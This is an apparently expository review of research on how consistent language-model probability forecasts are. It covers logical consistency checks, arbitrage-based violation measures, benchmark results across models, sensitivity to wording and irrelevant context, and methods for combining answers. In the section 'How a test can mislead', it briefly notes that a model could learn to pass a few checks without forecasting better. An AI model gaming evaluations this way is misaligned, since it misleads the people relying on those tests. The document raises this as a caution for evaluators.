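Fluri and colleagues introduced these checks to find errors in models whose answers people can't grade. They began with chess engines stronger than any human. Rotating a board without pawns shouldn't change who is winning, so if the engine's evaluation changes a lot, at least one evaluation must be wrong. For forecasts, they tested negation, paraphrase, Bayes' rule, and monotonicity over time (the number of people who have climbed Everest can't fall). GPT-4 did best on negation and worst on Bayes' rule, where 58.8% of its question sets had a violation above 0.2.

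Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) extended the list to ten in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. In the table, A, B and C are statements about the future, and P is the model's stated probability.

| Check | What the stated probabilities must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(B), if A and B mean the same |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B), if A implies B |
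| AndOr | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) |
| And | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and no lower than 0 or P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
| Or | P(A or B) is no lower than P(A) or P(B), and no higher than 1 or P(A) + P(B) |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) |
| Cond | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| CondCond | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
| ExpEvidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × (1 − P(B)) |

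The last check, less familiar than the others, compares a model's direct estimate with the one its conditional estimates imply. Suppose a model gives the governing party a 0.6 chance of winning a by-election, and gives a bill a 0.8 chance of passing if the party wins and 0.4 if it loses. The bill's overall chance must then be 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64, so a direct estimate of 0.70 is inconsistent with the others.

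Paleka and colleagues built the question sets from 242 questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that they generated from news articles. All resolved in the spring or summer of 2024, after the training data of the tested models ended. GPT-4o then wrote the negations, paraphrases and combinations. Each question included detailed criteria for deciding its outcome. A combined question had to include every detail from its parts because the forecaster would see it alone.

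Many combinations of real questions are logically valid but bizarre, such as the chance that SpaceX reaches a certain value given a rise in Sri Lanka's rice harvest. A model might answer these oddly just because nobody asks them. The researchers therefore had a language model rate up to 2,000 candidate combinations for relevance and kept the best 200 for each check. Another model call rejected sets that didn't have the intended logical structure. For example, "at least half of the world's population will live in Asia by 2050" doesn't imply "Asia will have at least 3 billion residents", because that depends on the size of the world's population. The final test had 500 sets for each check, and the forecaster answered every question separately.

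A low failure rate on randomly chosen questions doesn't rule out serious inconsistencies elsewhere, because random sampling can miss rare failures. In the chess experiments, Fluri and colleagues used a search algorithm that kept modifying the boards on which the engine's evaluations were most inconsistent, and it found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling.

### Measuring a violation

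The simplest measure for the bill is the gap between the total and 1, here 0.2. Fluri and colleagues used this gap for negation and a different formula for each of their other checks. But equal gaps can differ in importance. A model that gives 0.5 and 0.6 to a statement and its negation has a gap of 0.1, and so does one that gives 0.89 and 0.01. In the second case, one answer implies an 11% chance that the statement is false and the other implies 1%, a very large difference to anyone insuring against it. Separate formulas also make results from different checks hard to compare or add up.

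Paleka and colleagues score each check by the profit a trader could guarantee. If the model sold unlimited bets at fixed prices, any incoherence would allow an infinite profit. Andrews and Sarkar therefore cap the total stake and find the best bets with a linear programme. Paleka and colleagues instead imagine a market in which the price moves as the trader buys. A trader who moves the price of a statement from q to p receives ln(p/q) if the statement is true and ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it is false, where a negative amount is a loss.

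Let a be the model's probability that the bill will pass and b its probability that the bill will fail. The trader moves the first price to p and the second to 1 − p, so that they sum to 1. The total profit is

$$\ln\frac{p}{a}+\ln\frac{p}{1-b}\ \text{ if the bill passes,}\qquad \ln\frac{1-p}{1-a}+\ln\frac{1-p}{b}\ \text{ if it fails.}$$

Raising p increases the profit if the bill passes and reduces it if the bill fails. The guaranteed profit is the smaller of the two, so it is largest when they are equal. Setting them equal gives

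$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\sqrt{\frac{a(1-b)}{(1-a)b}}$$

and putting this p back into either expression gives the violation:

$$V=-2\ln\!\Big(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)b}\Big)$$

If the model is coherent, then b = 1 − a, so the bracket equals 1 and the violation V is zero. For the bill, a = 0.7 and b = 0.5, so the square roots are 0.592 and 0.387, which sum to 0.979, and V is about 0.043. The trader's price for passage is 0.604, which is also the nearest coherent forecast under the logarithmic rule. Paleka and colleagues tried using such prices as improved forecasts in a system called ArbitrageForecaster.

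The measure gives larger violations for extreme probabilities, as intended. It gives 0.010 for the pair 0.5 and 0.6, but 0.057 for 0.89 and 0.01. It also works for conditional questions, where the bet is cancelled if the condition isn't met. Suppose a model gives the bill a 0.8 chance of passing the lower house, a 0.5 chance of passing the upper house if it gets there, and a 0.5 chance of passing both. The first two probabilities imply that the last should be 0.4, so the violation is 0.010. Most of the ten checks have no convenient formula, so a computer finds the trader's best prices numerically.

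The other measure comes from statistics. Imagine a coherent forecaster that simulates the future n times and reports the share of simulations in which each event happens, using new simulations for every question. Its reports will miss the true probabilities slightly. A share based on a true probability T has a variance of T(1 − T)/n, and the variances of two independent reports add. Paleka and colleagues therefore divide the gap by the square root of the summed variances, leaving out n and using the reported probabilities in place of the unknown true ones:

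$$v=\frac{|a+b-1|}{\sqrt{a(1-a)+b(1-b)+0.001}}$$

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when a model is certain. For the bill, v = 0.2/√0.461, or about 0.29. Multiplying v by √n gives how many standard deviations the reports are from coherence.

### The threshold

Hardly any model satisfies an equation exactly, so the tester needs a cut-off. Paleka and colleagues count a violation when the guaranteed profit is at least 0.01, which is roughly the profit when a model assigns a total of 110% to two outcomes of which exactly one will happen. They acknowledge that this cut-off is arbitrary. The bill's 0.043 is more than four times the cut-off.

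For the statistical measure, they set n to 400 and allow 2.58 standard deviations, the usual range for 99% confidence. The threshold is therefore 2.58/√400 = 0.129. The bill's 0.29 is again well above it, at almost six standard deviations.

The 400 simulations set how strict the test is and don't estimate how noisy any model is. If the tester used answer frequencies, n should be the actual number of answers. For example, if the 0.7 and 0.5 were shares of about 100 replies each, the gap would be about 2.9 standard deviations, still enough to count. With 16 replies each, it would be only 1.2 standard deviations, and chance could easily explain it.

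The reported failure rate depends largely on the threshold. Fluri and colleagues counted only negation gaps above 0.2, so they wouldn't have counted the bill, with a gap of exactly 0.2, as a large violation. They report a failure rate of 10.9% for GPT-4, while Paleka and colleagues report 58% for the later model o1-mini. This difference doesn't show that models got worse, because the later study uses a threshold about half as large. Publishing the full distribution of violations would avoid much of this confusion.

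### What the 2024 models did

The next table gives failure rates at the 0.01 threshold for o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model. It also gives the correlation across forecasters between violations and Brier scores. A positive correlation means that less coherent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | o1-mini failures, market questions | o1-mini failures, news questions | Correlation with Brier score, market questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
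|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| AndOr | 65% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | 60% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Cond | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CondCond | 30% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| ExpEvidence | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

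The Consequence and And checks are inequalities, so a wide range of answers can pass, while the negation check requires two probabilities to add up to exactly 1. o1-mini's low failure rates on Consequence and And therefore don't necessarily mean that it is better at reasoning about implication than about negation.

Checks on conditional probabilities tracked accuracy most closely in both sets of questions. Negation, the check that testers try first, had a correlation of 0.60 on market questions and −0.36 on news questions, so it is a poor guide to accuracy by itself. The total violation across all ten checks had correlations of 0.62 on market questions and 0.49 on news questions, or 0.85 and 0.66 with the statistical measure.

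These correlations come from only about a dozen forecasters, several of which used the same model with different prompts. More capable models may also be both more coherent and more accurate, without either property causing the other. To gauge this, Paleka and colleagues correlated the Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and got 0.55 on market questions and 0.38 on news questions. The total violation correlated more strongly with the Brier scores on both sets. This supports using coherence as an early sign of accuracy, but all the models date from 2024 or before, and the relationship may differ in current ones.

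### How a test can mislead

A forecaster that answers 50% to everything is useless, but it passes seven of the ten checks. Its probabilities for a statement and its negation sum to 1, its answers to paraphrases match, and it never gives an event a higher probability than anything that event implies. It fails the But check, because 0.5 doesn't equal 0.5 + 0.5, and the two product checks. On the Cond check, its answers imply 0.25 for the conjunction but it gives 0.5, a violation of 0.069. Paleka and colleagues therefore warn that a model could learn to do well on a few checks without forecasting any better. Using a variety of checks, including the product rule, and reporting accuracy on resolved questions make this harder.

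A faulty question set causes the opposite error by making a coherent model look incoherent. "Will the bill pass the legislature by June?" and "Will the bill become law by June?" look like paraphrases, but the bill could pass and then be vetoed. "Will the legislature reject the bill by June?" looks like the negation, but there may be no vote at all. A model that gives 0.7 to passing and 0.1 to rejection may be assigning the other 0.2 to a delay. Combined questions are also hard to phrase. Paleka and colleagues included a warning in their GPT-4o prompt that "Will P happen or will Q happen?" can sound like a request to choose between the two.

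Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand but still listed possible faulty ones as a limitation. Such faults matter more as models improve. If 3% of the question sets are faulty, they hardly affect a measured failure rate of 50%, but they could account for most of a failure rate of 4%. When the failure rate is that low, someone has to read each violation before attributing it to the model.

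### When the answers are coherent but absurd

FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* argues that the simple checks have become too easy. The company tests forecasting agents, in which a model spends several minutes reading dozens of web pages before it answers. It says that the checks catch only very bad forecasters and that agents built on frontier models rarely fail them outright, though it gives no failure rates. In its example, an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that Russia will invade Austria. These estimates are coherent, since 7 is less than 8, but they imply that if Russia invades any European country other than Ukraine, there is about an 88% chance that it invades Austria.

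If a model gives the bill a 70% chance of passing by June and a 71% chance of passing by December, its estimates satisfy the Consequence check. But they imply that if the bill hasn't passed by June, it has only a 1 in 30 chance of passing in the next six months, which would be similarly absurd if the legislature were still debating it.

*OptimismBench* (2026) partly supports the claim about simple checks. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3, gave a conjunction a higher probability than one of its parts in 0–10% of cases, though "rarely" may be too strong for a model that fails one conjunction in ten. When the benchmark added evidence pointing in one direction, the models' probabilities did not move steadily in that direction in 27–47% of cases. This second test depends on a judgement about what the evidence supports, so it is closer to the Austria example than to a law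 of probability.

FutureSearch's *Does each forecaster hold one world model?* describes an alternative method, which looks for forecasts that don't fit together as a view of the world. The method groups related questions into themes, compares an agent's forecasts with a single view of each theme, and revises those that don't fit. The measure of inconsistency is the average number of percentage points the forecasts have to move. In the invasion example, a sensible revision would raise the 8% slightly and lower the 7% a lot.

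FutureSearch applied this to nine agents on 1,430 questions. The most consistent agent, which used Claude Opus 5, needed an average revision of 0.96 points and was also the most accurate. The least consistent, which used Claude Sonnet 5, needed 2.04 points and was the least accurate. The rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. Differences in consistency were statistically significant for 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, compared with 22 for Brier scores.

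The revisions lowered the Brier scores of all nine agents, four of them significantly, although the largest gain was only 0.0031. So the method finds real errors, but it may not measure only inconsistency. The reviewing model needs information about Austria to decide that an invasion of Austria is unlikely, and an agent may need large revisions just because the reviewer has more information. The score then partly measures disagreement with a good forecaster, which would be related to accuracy even if every agent were equally consistent. The ten logical checks avoid this problem because their equations hold whatever anyone believes about the bill.

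## How far models' probabilities shift with question, wording and context

Some conflicts appear only when a tester compares more than two probabilities at once. Suppose a model gives the bill a 40% chance of passing by June, a 40% chance of passing later and a 40% chance of never passing. Exactly one of these will happen, so the probabilities should sum to 100%, but they sum to 120%. Checking them in pairs would miss the problem, because any two are compatible. Andrews and Sarkar's measure, the largest profit a bettor could guarantee, accounts for every conflict among the answers to the questions asked.

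### From guaranteed profit to distance

The calculation begins with a list of outcomes detailed enough to settle every question. The bill has two, passing and failing. The bettor chooses a stake for each statement, positive to bet on it and negative to bet against it, and the sizes of the stakes can't sum to more than 1. A bet of b on a statement costs b times the model's probability, and pays b if the statement is true. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if statement i is true in outcome j, and 0 if it isn't. The largest guaranteed profit is then

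$$\ell=\max_{\sum_i|b_i|\le 1}\ \min_j\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i)$$

The sum is the bettor's profit in outcome j, and the minimum is the bettor's profit in the worst outcome. Because the profit is linear in the stakes, finding the best bets is a linear programme, which standard software solves exactly.

For the bill, the bettor does best by betting half a unit against each statement. The bettor collects 0.35 for the ticket on passing and 0.25 for the ticket on failing, then pays out 0.50 on whichever comes true, for a guaranteed profit of 0.10 per unit staked.

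The same number measures how far the model's answers are from being coherent. A forecast of 0.6 for passing and 0.4 for failing is coherent, and it differs from each of the model's answers by 0.1. If 0.6 and 0.4 were the true probabilities, no bet at the model's prices could have an expected profit above 0.1 per unit staked, and a profit that is certain can't exceed the expected one. Every coherent forecast limits the bettor's profit in this way. Andrews and Sarkar use the minimax theorem, a standard result about games, to show that the best bets reach the lowest of these limits:

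$$\ell=\min_{q\ \text{coherent}}\ \max_i\ |q_i-p_i|$$

A profit of 0.10 means that every coherent forecast differs from at least one of the model's answers by 10 percentage points or more. For the three answers of 40%, the profit is 0.067, because each has to fall by 6.7 points.

Adding a question can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it, so a model may look less coherent just because the tester asked it more questions.

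### Fifteen models on the same stocks

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about the next day's return for two stocks on each of 50 dates in late 2025. Each prompt gave the stock's last 60 daily returns but not its name. They measured returns in standard deviations and divided them into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. They asked whether the return would fall in each of the 14 combinations that include at least one range but not all four. For example, one question was whether the return would fall below −1. They asked each question in a separate session. The open model GPT-OSS-120B answered each question five times, and the other models answered once.

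GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent model, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.0021. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 0.199, almost a hundred times as much. As distances, these figures mean that GPT-OSS-120B's answers were on average about a fifth of a percentage point from a coherent set, while at least one of Mistral's answers was about 20 points off. The bill's guaranteed profit of 0.10 is about half of Mistral's average. The test included Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are all newer than GPT-OSS-120B, so newer models aren't always more coherent.

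Accuracy varied far less. Average Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, and Andrews and Sarkar could distinguish only 32 of the 105 pairs of models by accuracy, compared with 101 by coherence. This is probably due largely to the randomness of returns. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew the exact curve would still expect a Brier score of about 0.205 on these 14 questions. The Brier score also penalizes moderate errors lightly.

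The two rankings were still close, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the newer models' training data may have included the returns they were predicting. That would distort their accuracy scores, though any incoherence would still be a flaw.

### Questions that link events

Andrews and Sarkar ran the rest of their experiments only on GPT-OSS-120B. In one, they showed it the returns of two stocks and asked about each stock separately, then added 16 questions about both, such as whether both returns would fall below −1. The added questions raised the guaranteed profit by 0.0024, which was more than the model's original score.

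Some increase was likely, because a larger set of questions gives the bettor more probabilities to bet against. To separate the effect of set size from the effect of how closely the questions were related, the researchers compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely they were related. A linked set might include the chance that stock A falls below −1, and the chances that it does so while stock B lands in each of its four ranges. Those four probabilities must sum to the first. A dispersed set also had four questions about both stocks, but they were chosen so that no such sum applied. The guaranteed profit was about 0.001 higher for the linked sets, and about 0.002 higher when the questions linked two days instead of two stocks.

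A model that gives consistent answers about the bill alone could therefore still contradict itself when asked about the bill and a by-election together. Answers about the distant future were also less consistent. For one-day returns 2, 5 and 10 years ahead, the average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the next-day figure.

### The effect of an irrelevant sentence

Another experiment added a short note from the person requesting the forecast. One read "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". In others, the person mentioned having had coffee, being scared about the stock, or having savings invested in the company. Most of the seven notes significantly increased incoherence, sometimes tenfold. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and from one containing the words "my gut says the probability is around 70%".

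A note that never changes could make answers conflict with one another by pulling them all towards the same number. Suppose it pulls every answer a tenth of the way towards 70%. A model that would have given 0.16 to a sharp fall and 0.84 to its negation now gives 0.214 and 0.826, which sum to 1.04. The guaranteed profit is 0.02, about ten times GPT-OSS-120B's usual score. A pull this slight would be hard to notice in any single answer. Andrews and Sarkar didn't test this explanation, and it can't be the full explanation, because the note about coffee contains no number.

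The gut-feeling note is a less fair test than the others. It gave 70% for every question, even when a question was the negation of an earlier one, so the notes contradicted each other. A model that gave some weight to the user's opinion in each session would become incoherent for a fairly good reason, whereas a model has no good reason to change its estimates because of the phone battery.

Relevant information didn't reliably make the model's answers more coherent. Telling it how often recent returns had fallen in each range helped, but adding a news headline about the company made its answers much less coherent, as did telling it to count the returns in each range and start from those proportions. To find out how coherent a model will be in a product, it's best to test it with that product's prompt.

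Putting all 14 questions in one prompt nearly eliminated the incoherence. Asking about an event and its complement together also reduced it, but pairing events without such a direct relationship increased it. Grouping seems to help by putting questions whose answers have to agree in the same prompt.

### Scatter and stable contradiction

The model's estimates of 70% that the bill passes and 50% that it fails could conflict only because its answers vary randomly. If many repetitions gave averages of 60% for passing and 40% for failing, averaging would remove the conflict. If the averages stayed at 70% and 50%, the contradiction would be stable, and asking again would not resolve it.

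GPT-OSS-120B's conflicts were mostly stable, since 95% of its answers were identical across the five passes. But repeating a prompt word for word shows only the variation from sampling. An answer that is identical on every pass can still change when the wording changes from "What is the probability that" to "How likely is it that".

*Latent Coherence* measured that second kind of scatter in seven models available in October 2026. One of its puzzles gives news reports about whether a factory will close and each source's record of past reports. The model estimates the chance of closure directly. In separate sessions, it also estimates the chance that a particular source is careful, and the chance of closure if that source is careful and if it is careless. These three answers imply a second estimate of the chance of closure, which should match the direct one.

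The study expressed the gap r between the two estimates in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and asked some of the questions in three wordings. Gaps of 0.3, −0.3 and 0 for one puzzle would look like scatter, while gaps of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 would look like a stable contradiction. If σ² is the average variance between wordings and r̄ is a puzzle's average gap, the size of the persistent part is

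$$\sqrt{\text{mean}(\bar r^{\,2})-\sigma^2/3}$$

The subtraction removes the scatter that remains after averaging three wordings. A gap of 0.1 in log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. The gap for the bill is 0.85, because one answer puts its chance of passing at 70% and the other implies 50%.

| Model | Average gap | Scatter between wordings | Persistent part (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
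| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) |

Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 have the same average gap, but GLM's gaps are mostly scatter, so averaging over wordings should help it more. The intervals are wide because the estimates rest on only 83 cases per model. In most models, the persistent gaps pointed in different directions on different puzzles, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not correct them. Probabilities were no more coherent under the wording that led a model to reason for longer than under the others.

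Forecasts from systems that search the web also vary because each question can turn up different articles. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system, built on GPT-5.1, on questions from mid-2026 about real events. For a question and its negation, the squared gap between the sum of the two probabilities and 1 averaged 0.047. The squared gap for the bill would be 0.04, so a conflict of that size is ordinary for this system, although a few very large gaps could account for much of the average. Sets of three or more mutually exclusive outcomes had a higher average of 0.224, equivalent to probabilities that sum to about 1.47 or 0.53.

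Averaging ten complete runs of the system reduced these squared errors by 42%. Averaging ten independent runs should remove nine-tenths of the random variance, so a little under half of the squared error probably came from random variation between runs, and the rest was probably consistent across runs.

### Where stable contradictions could come from

Zhu and Griffiths proposed in 2024 that scatter and contradiction share a cause. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events, half of them about English weather and half about politics. For each pair of events A and B, they asked for six probabilities and combined them into expressions that should equal zero, such as

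$$P(A)+P(B\text{ but not }A)-P(A\text{ or }B)$$

The results were usually above zero, by an amount that depended on the number of terms. Expressions with as many plus signs as minus signs came out near zero. Those with one extra plus sign were clearly above zero, and those with two were about twice as far above it, a pattern people also show.

Psychologists have explained it in people with a model called the Bayesian Sampler. It assumes that a forecaster has a coherent underlying probability θ but can't read it off directly. The forecaster draws N mental samples and blends them with a prior that pulls towards one half, whose strength is β. The mean and variance of its answers are

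$$\text{mean}=\frac{N\theta+\beta}{N+2\beta},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{N\,\theta(1-\theta)}{(N+2\beta)^2}$$

With N = 8 and β = 1, underlying probabilities of 0.3 for A, 0.2 for B but not A, and 0.5 for A or B produce average answers of 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50. The first two sum to 0.60 instead of 0.50. The formula also predicts that answers near one half will vary most, and Zhu and Griffiths found this when they asked the models each question five times.

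If this account is right, averaging repeated answers would remove the scatter but leave the pull towards one half. Only more samples per answer would reduce both. But the evidence for this account is weak, because Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that a rival account, in which random noise corrupts coherent probabilities, fits their data equally well. All four language models are also now old.

The pull towards one half also can't explain the bill's 120% total. It would turn 0.7 and 0.3 into 0.66 and 0.34, which still sum to 1. Something else must raise the total, and *OptimismBench* shows that totals above 100% are common. It asked 16 models for the chances of success and failure in 60 everyday scenarios, 5 to 10 times each. Fourteen models' totals averaged more than 100%, with GPT-5.4 at 110% and GLM-4.7-flash at 116.6%. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged about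 95% and 92%.

The benchmark's score detects a tendency to overrate whatever the question asks about, which is one possible explanation for the bill's 120%. The score doesn't support the benchmark's interpretation of a total above 100% as optimism, because a model that gives 70% to success and 50% to failure gets the same score as one that gives 50% to success and 70% to failure.

This tendency persisted across temperatures and six languages. Training after the initial text-prediction stage raised the totals in some models and lowered them in others. The chat version's totals were 15 to 41 points higher than the original's in all four pairs of Llama models, and 6 to 16 points lower in all five pairs of Qwen models.

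### When earlier answers are in view

GPT-5 looked almost perfectly coherent in one study, though the way its questions were presented probably helped. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, repeated an experiment in which Americans had estimated the chances of Joe Biden and Donald Trump winning various states in 2020. In each of 553 runs, they gave GPT-5 the age, sex, education and home state of one human participant and asked it for 78 probabilities.

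When GPT-5 estimated the two candidates' chances of winning a single state, the sum of its estimates differed from 100% by an average of 0.004 percentage points. People's sums were off by about 25 points. But GPT-5 could see its seven most recent questions and answers, and the six questions about single states came first. When it estimated a candidate's chance in Ohio, for example, it could see any estimate it had already given for the opponent. The result shows that GPT-5 can make its answers agree when it can see them, but not whether they would agree across separate sessions. Imannezhad and colleagues expected the number of visible earlier answers to matter little, but they didn't vary it.

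GPT-5 did worse on questions about two states, most of which came after its single-state answers were no longer in its context. It rated a combination such as "Biden wins Ohio and Missouri" as more likely than one of its parts in 18.8% of cases, compared with 58.5% for people. It almost never rated a combination as more likely than both parts, a mistake that made up 37% of the human errors. Knowing how the election turned out doesn't explain the low rate, because GPT-5 made even fewer such errors about the 2028 election. Some of its errors may also have been tiny, since a difference of one percentage point counted as an error.

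GPT-5 rated "A or B" less likely than one of its parts in 18.7% of cases. Runs with more of these errors also had more of the opposite error, rating "A and B" more likely than one of its parts. The correlation was 0.97, while in people the two errors were unrelated. Imannezhad and colleagues suggest that a single mechanism produces both, and point to a similarity with a theory that models human judgement with the mathematics of quantum mechanics. The correlation may have a simpler explanation, because "Biden wins Ohio or Missouri" is the negation of "Trump wins Ohio and Missouri". If a model handles negation correctly, underrating the first is the same mistake as overrating the second, so the two error rates have to match.

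Earlier models did much worse when given only one statement at a time. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, wrote negated, narrower and broader versions of 517 uncertain claims about history, science and other subjects. GPT-4o's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to more than 10 points above or below 100% in 59% of pairs, and more than 15 points above or below in 46%. For the small Llama 3 model, the sum was off by more than 15 points in about 90% of pairs. Each probability was the average of five answers, so random variation between answers probably doesn't explain most of these gaps. Asking the models to think step by step barely changed the average failure rate.

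Freedman and Toni also found that GPT-4o failed to give a narrower claim a lower probability than the original in 34% of cases, counting ties as failures. A tie, such as 30% for both claims, is suspicious when one is clearly less likely, but it doesn't break any law of probability.

### Changing an estimate when evidence arrives

When a model is given new evidence, its probabilities should also change by the amount Bayes' theorem requires. Suppose a model gives the bill a 70% chance, or odds of 7 to 3, and is then told that a committee has approved it. If the model's probability of approval is three times as high for a bill that will pass as for one that won't, its odds should triple to 21 to 3, a probability of 87.5%. In general, the change in the log-odds should equal the log of the likelihood ratio, which is ln 3 here.

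In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested whether the probabilities that models assign to pieces of text change with new evidence as Bayes' theorem requires. In one example, "My favourite author is" could end with "Jane Austen" or "William Shakespeare". They measured how much more likely Austen became, relative to Shakespeare, once the text also said that the speaker preferred social observers. They compared this with the change implied by the probability the model gave to the remark about social observers after each author's name. Across 6,460 such cases, they calculated the correlation between the actual and implied changes.

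The correlation rose steadily with model size and ranged from about 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model. But a correlation can be high even if every change is too small, and every model in this test changed its estimates too little. The largest Llama and Qwen models changed theirs by a little under half the correct amount. At 45% of the correct change, the committee's approval would raise the bill's chance from 70% to only 79%.

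Imran and colleagues suspect the shortfall comes partly from the remarks they used as evidence, which were much less probable as text than the authors' names. They tested only models with up to about 14 billion parameters that had not been trained as assistants.

Recent reasoning models do far better when the task supplies the numbers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gave models starting probabilities and a series of laboratory test results, using invented protein classes and tests so that the models couldn't rely on memory. Models generally broke Bayes' theorem when they answered without reasoning, but modern models using reasoning calculated the correct probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When they could also run code, they closely approximated answers that have no exact formula.

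Models in other studies were also more coherent when calculating with given probabilities than when forming their own. In *Latent Coherence*, the average gap was at most 0.055 for every model on the simpler puzzles that stated all the probabilities. It rose to between 0.08 and 0.38 when descriptions such as "usually" replaced the numbers in the puzzles about news sources. In *OptimismBench*, the models' totals came to exactly 100% when the scenario stated the base rate. People who ask for forecasts usually don't have the probabilities to supply, so success on calculation puzzles is weak evidence that a model's forecasts will be coherent.

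### Evidence from other subjects

Andrews and Sarkar warn that their results come from one subject, and that their ranking of models might change under a different prompt. The results for the GPT-5.1 system suggest that the problem isn't limited to stocks. However, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested models on prediction-market questions and judged that most already reliably handled reworded prompts, mutually exclusive outcomes and nested events. FutureSearch makes a similar claim about agents built on frontier models, but this is hard to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' figures unless a few large failures dominate those figures.

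For models released in 2026, these studies cover stock returns, everyday scenarios, constructed puzzles and forecasting questions. None of them tests current models on scientific or historical claims like those Freedman and Toni used. Studies of clinical decisions have mainly tested whether a model's choices match its stated probabilities, not how far those probabilities shift. The biggest gap is the effect of irrelevant notes, because Andrews and Sarkar measured it in only one open model and on one subject, while people who ask for medical or legal advice routinely include irrelevant details.

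## Combining conflicting answers into one estimate

Someone planning around the bill can't act on both a 70% chance that it passes and a 50% chance that it fails. A quick fix is to read the second answer as a 50% chance of passing and average the two, which gives 60%. Whether 60% is better than 70% depends on what caused the conflict, because each way of combining answers removes a different kind of error. None of them helps when all the answers are wrong in the same direction.

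### Averaging repeats and rewordings

The simplest procedure is to ask one question several times in fresh sessions, or in several wordings, and average the answers. This assumes that the errors vary from answer to answer and point in different directions. Suppose that changes of wording move a model's answers with a variance of τ², and that answers to any one wording vary between sessions with a variance of σ². An analyst who asks m wordings k times each gets an average with a variance of

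$$\frac{\tau^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2}{mk}$$

Repeating the same wording reduces only the error from variation between sessions, while adding wordings also reduces the error from variation between wordings. If the standard deviation is 6 percentage points between wordings and 4 between sessions, the average of twelve answers to one wording has a standard deviation of 6.1 points. The average of one answer to each of twelve wordings has a standard deviation of 2.1 points.

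Averaging more answers does not reduce a bias that all the wordings share. For Gemini 3.8 Flash in *Latent Coherence*, averaging nine wordings would cut the scatter from 0.50 to about 0.17 in log-odds but leave the persistent gap at 0.28.

The gains from repeats alone can be small. *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (2026) combined repeated GPT-5 answers to eight numerical estimation problems, and the percentage error fell on all eight, by between about 0.43% and 10.68%. Some improvement was to be expected, because the error of an average can't exceed the average error of the answers in it. Where the gain was near zero, the answers were probably nearly all too high or nearly all too low.

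### Which wordings belong in the average

Two wordings belong in the same average only if neither could come true without the other. "Will the bill become law?" doesn't belong in an average about passing the legislature. It also makes sense to exclude wordings that add information, such as "Will the bill pass despite strong opposition?", because a good forecaster might lower its estimate on learning of the opposition.

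The set also needs to balance questions about passing with questions about failing. If a model overrates whatever outcome a question mentions, every wording of "will it pass" shares that bias, so averaging twenty of them still gives an inflated number. Subtracting the model's probability of failing from 1 gives an estimate of passing that is biased in the opposite direction. Suppose an analyst asks about passing in three wordings and gets 0.7 each time, then asks about failing once and gets 0.5. A plain average of the four implied probabilities of passing is 0.65, which only partly cancels the bias. Averaging the estimates within each side first, and then averaging the two results, gives 0.60.

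Near-copies cause a similar problem, because a source gains weight just by repeating itself. In *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, Hess and Levine (2024) propose that a combined estimate shouldn't depend on how a source presents the same information, a property they call content invariance. If a meteorologist gives a 70% chance of clouds, adding a 30% chance of sun provides no new information, so it shouldn't change the combined estimate.

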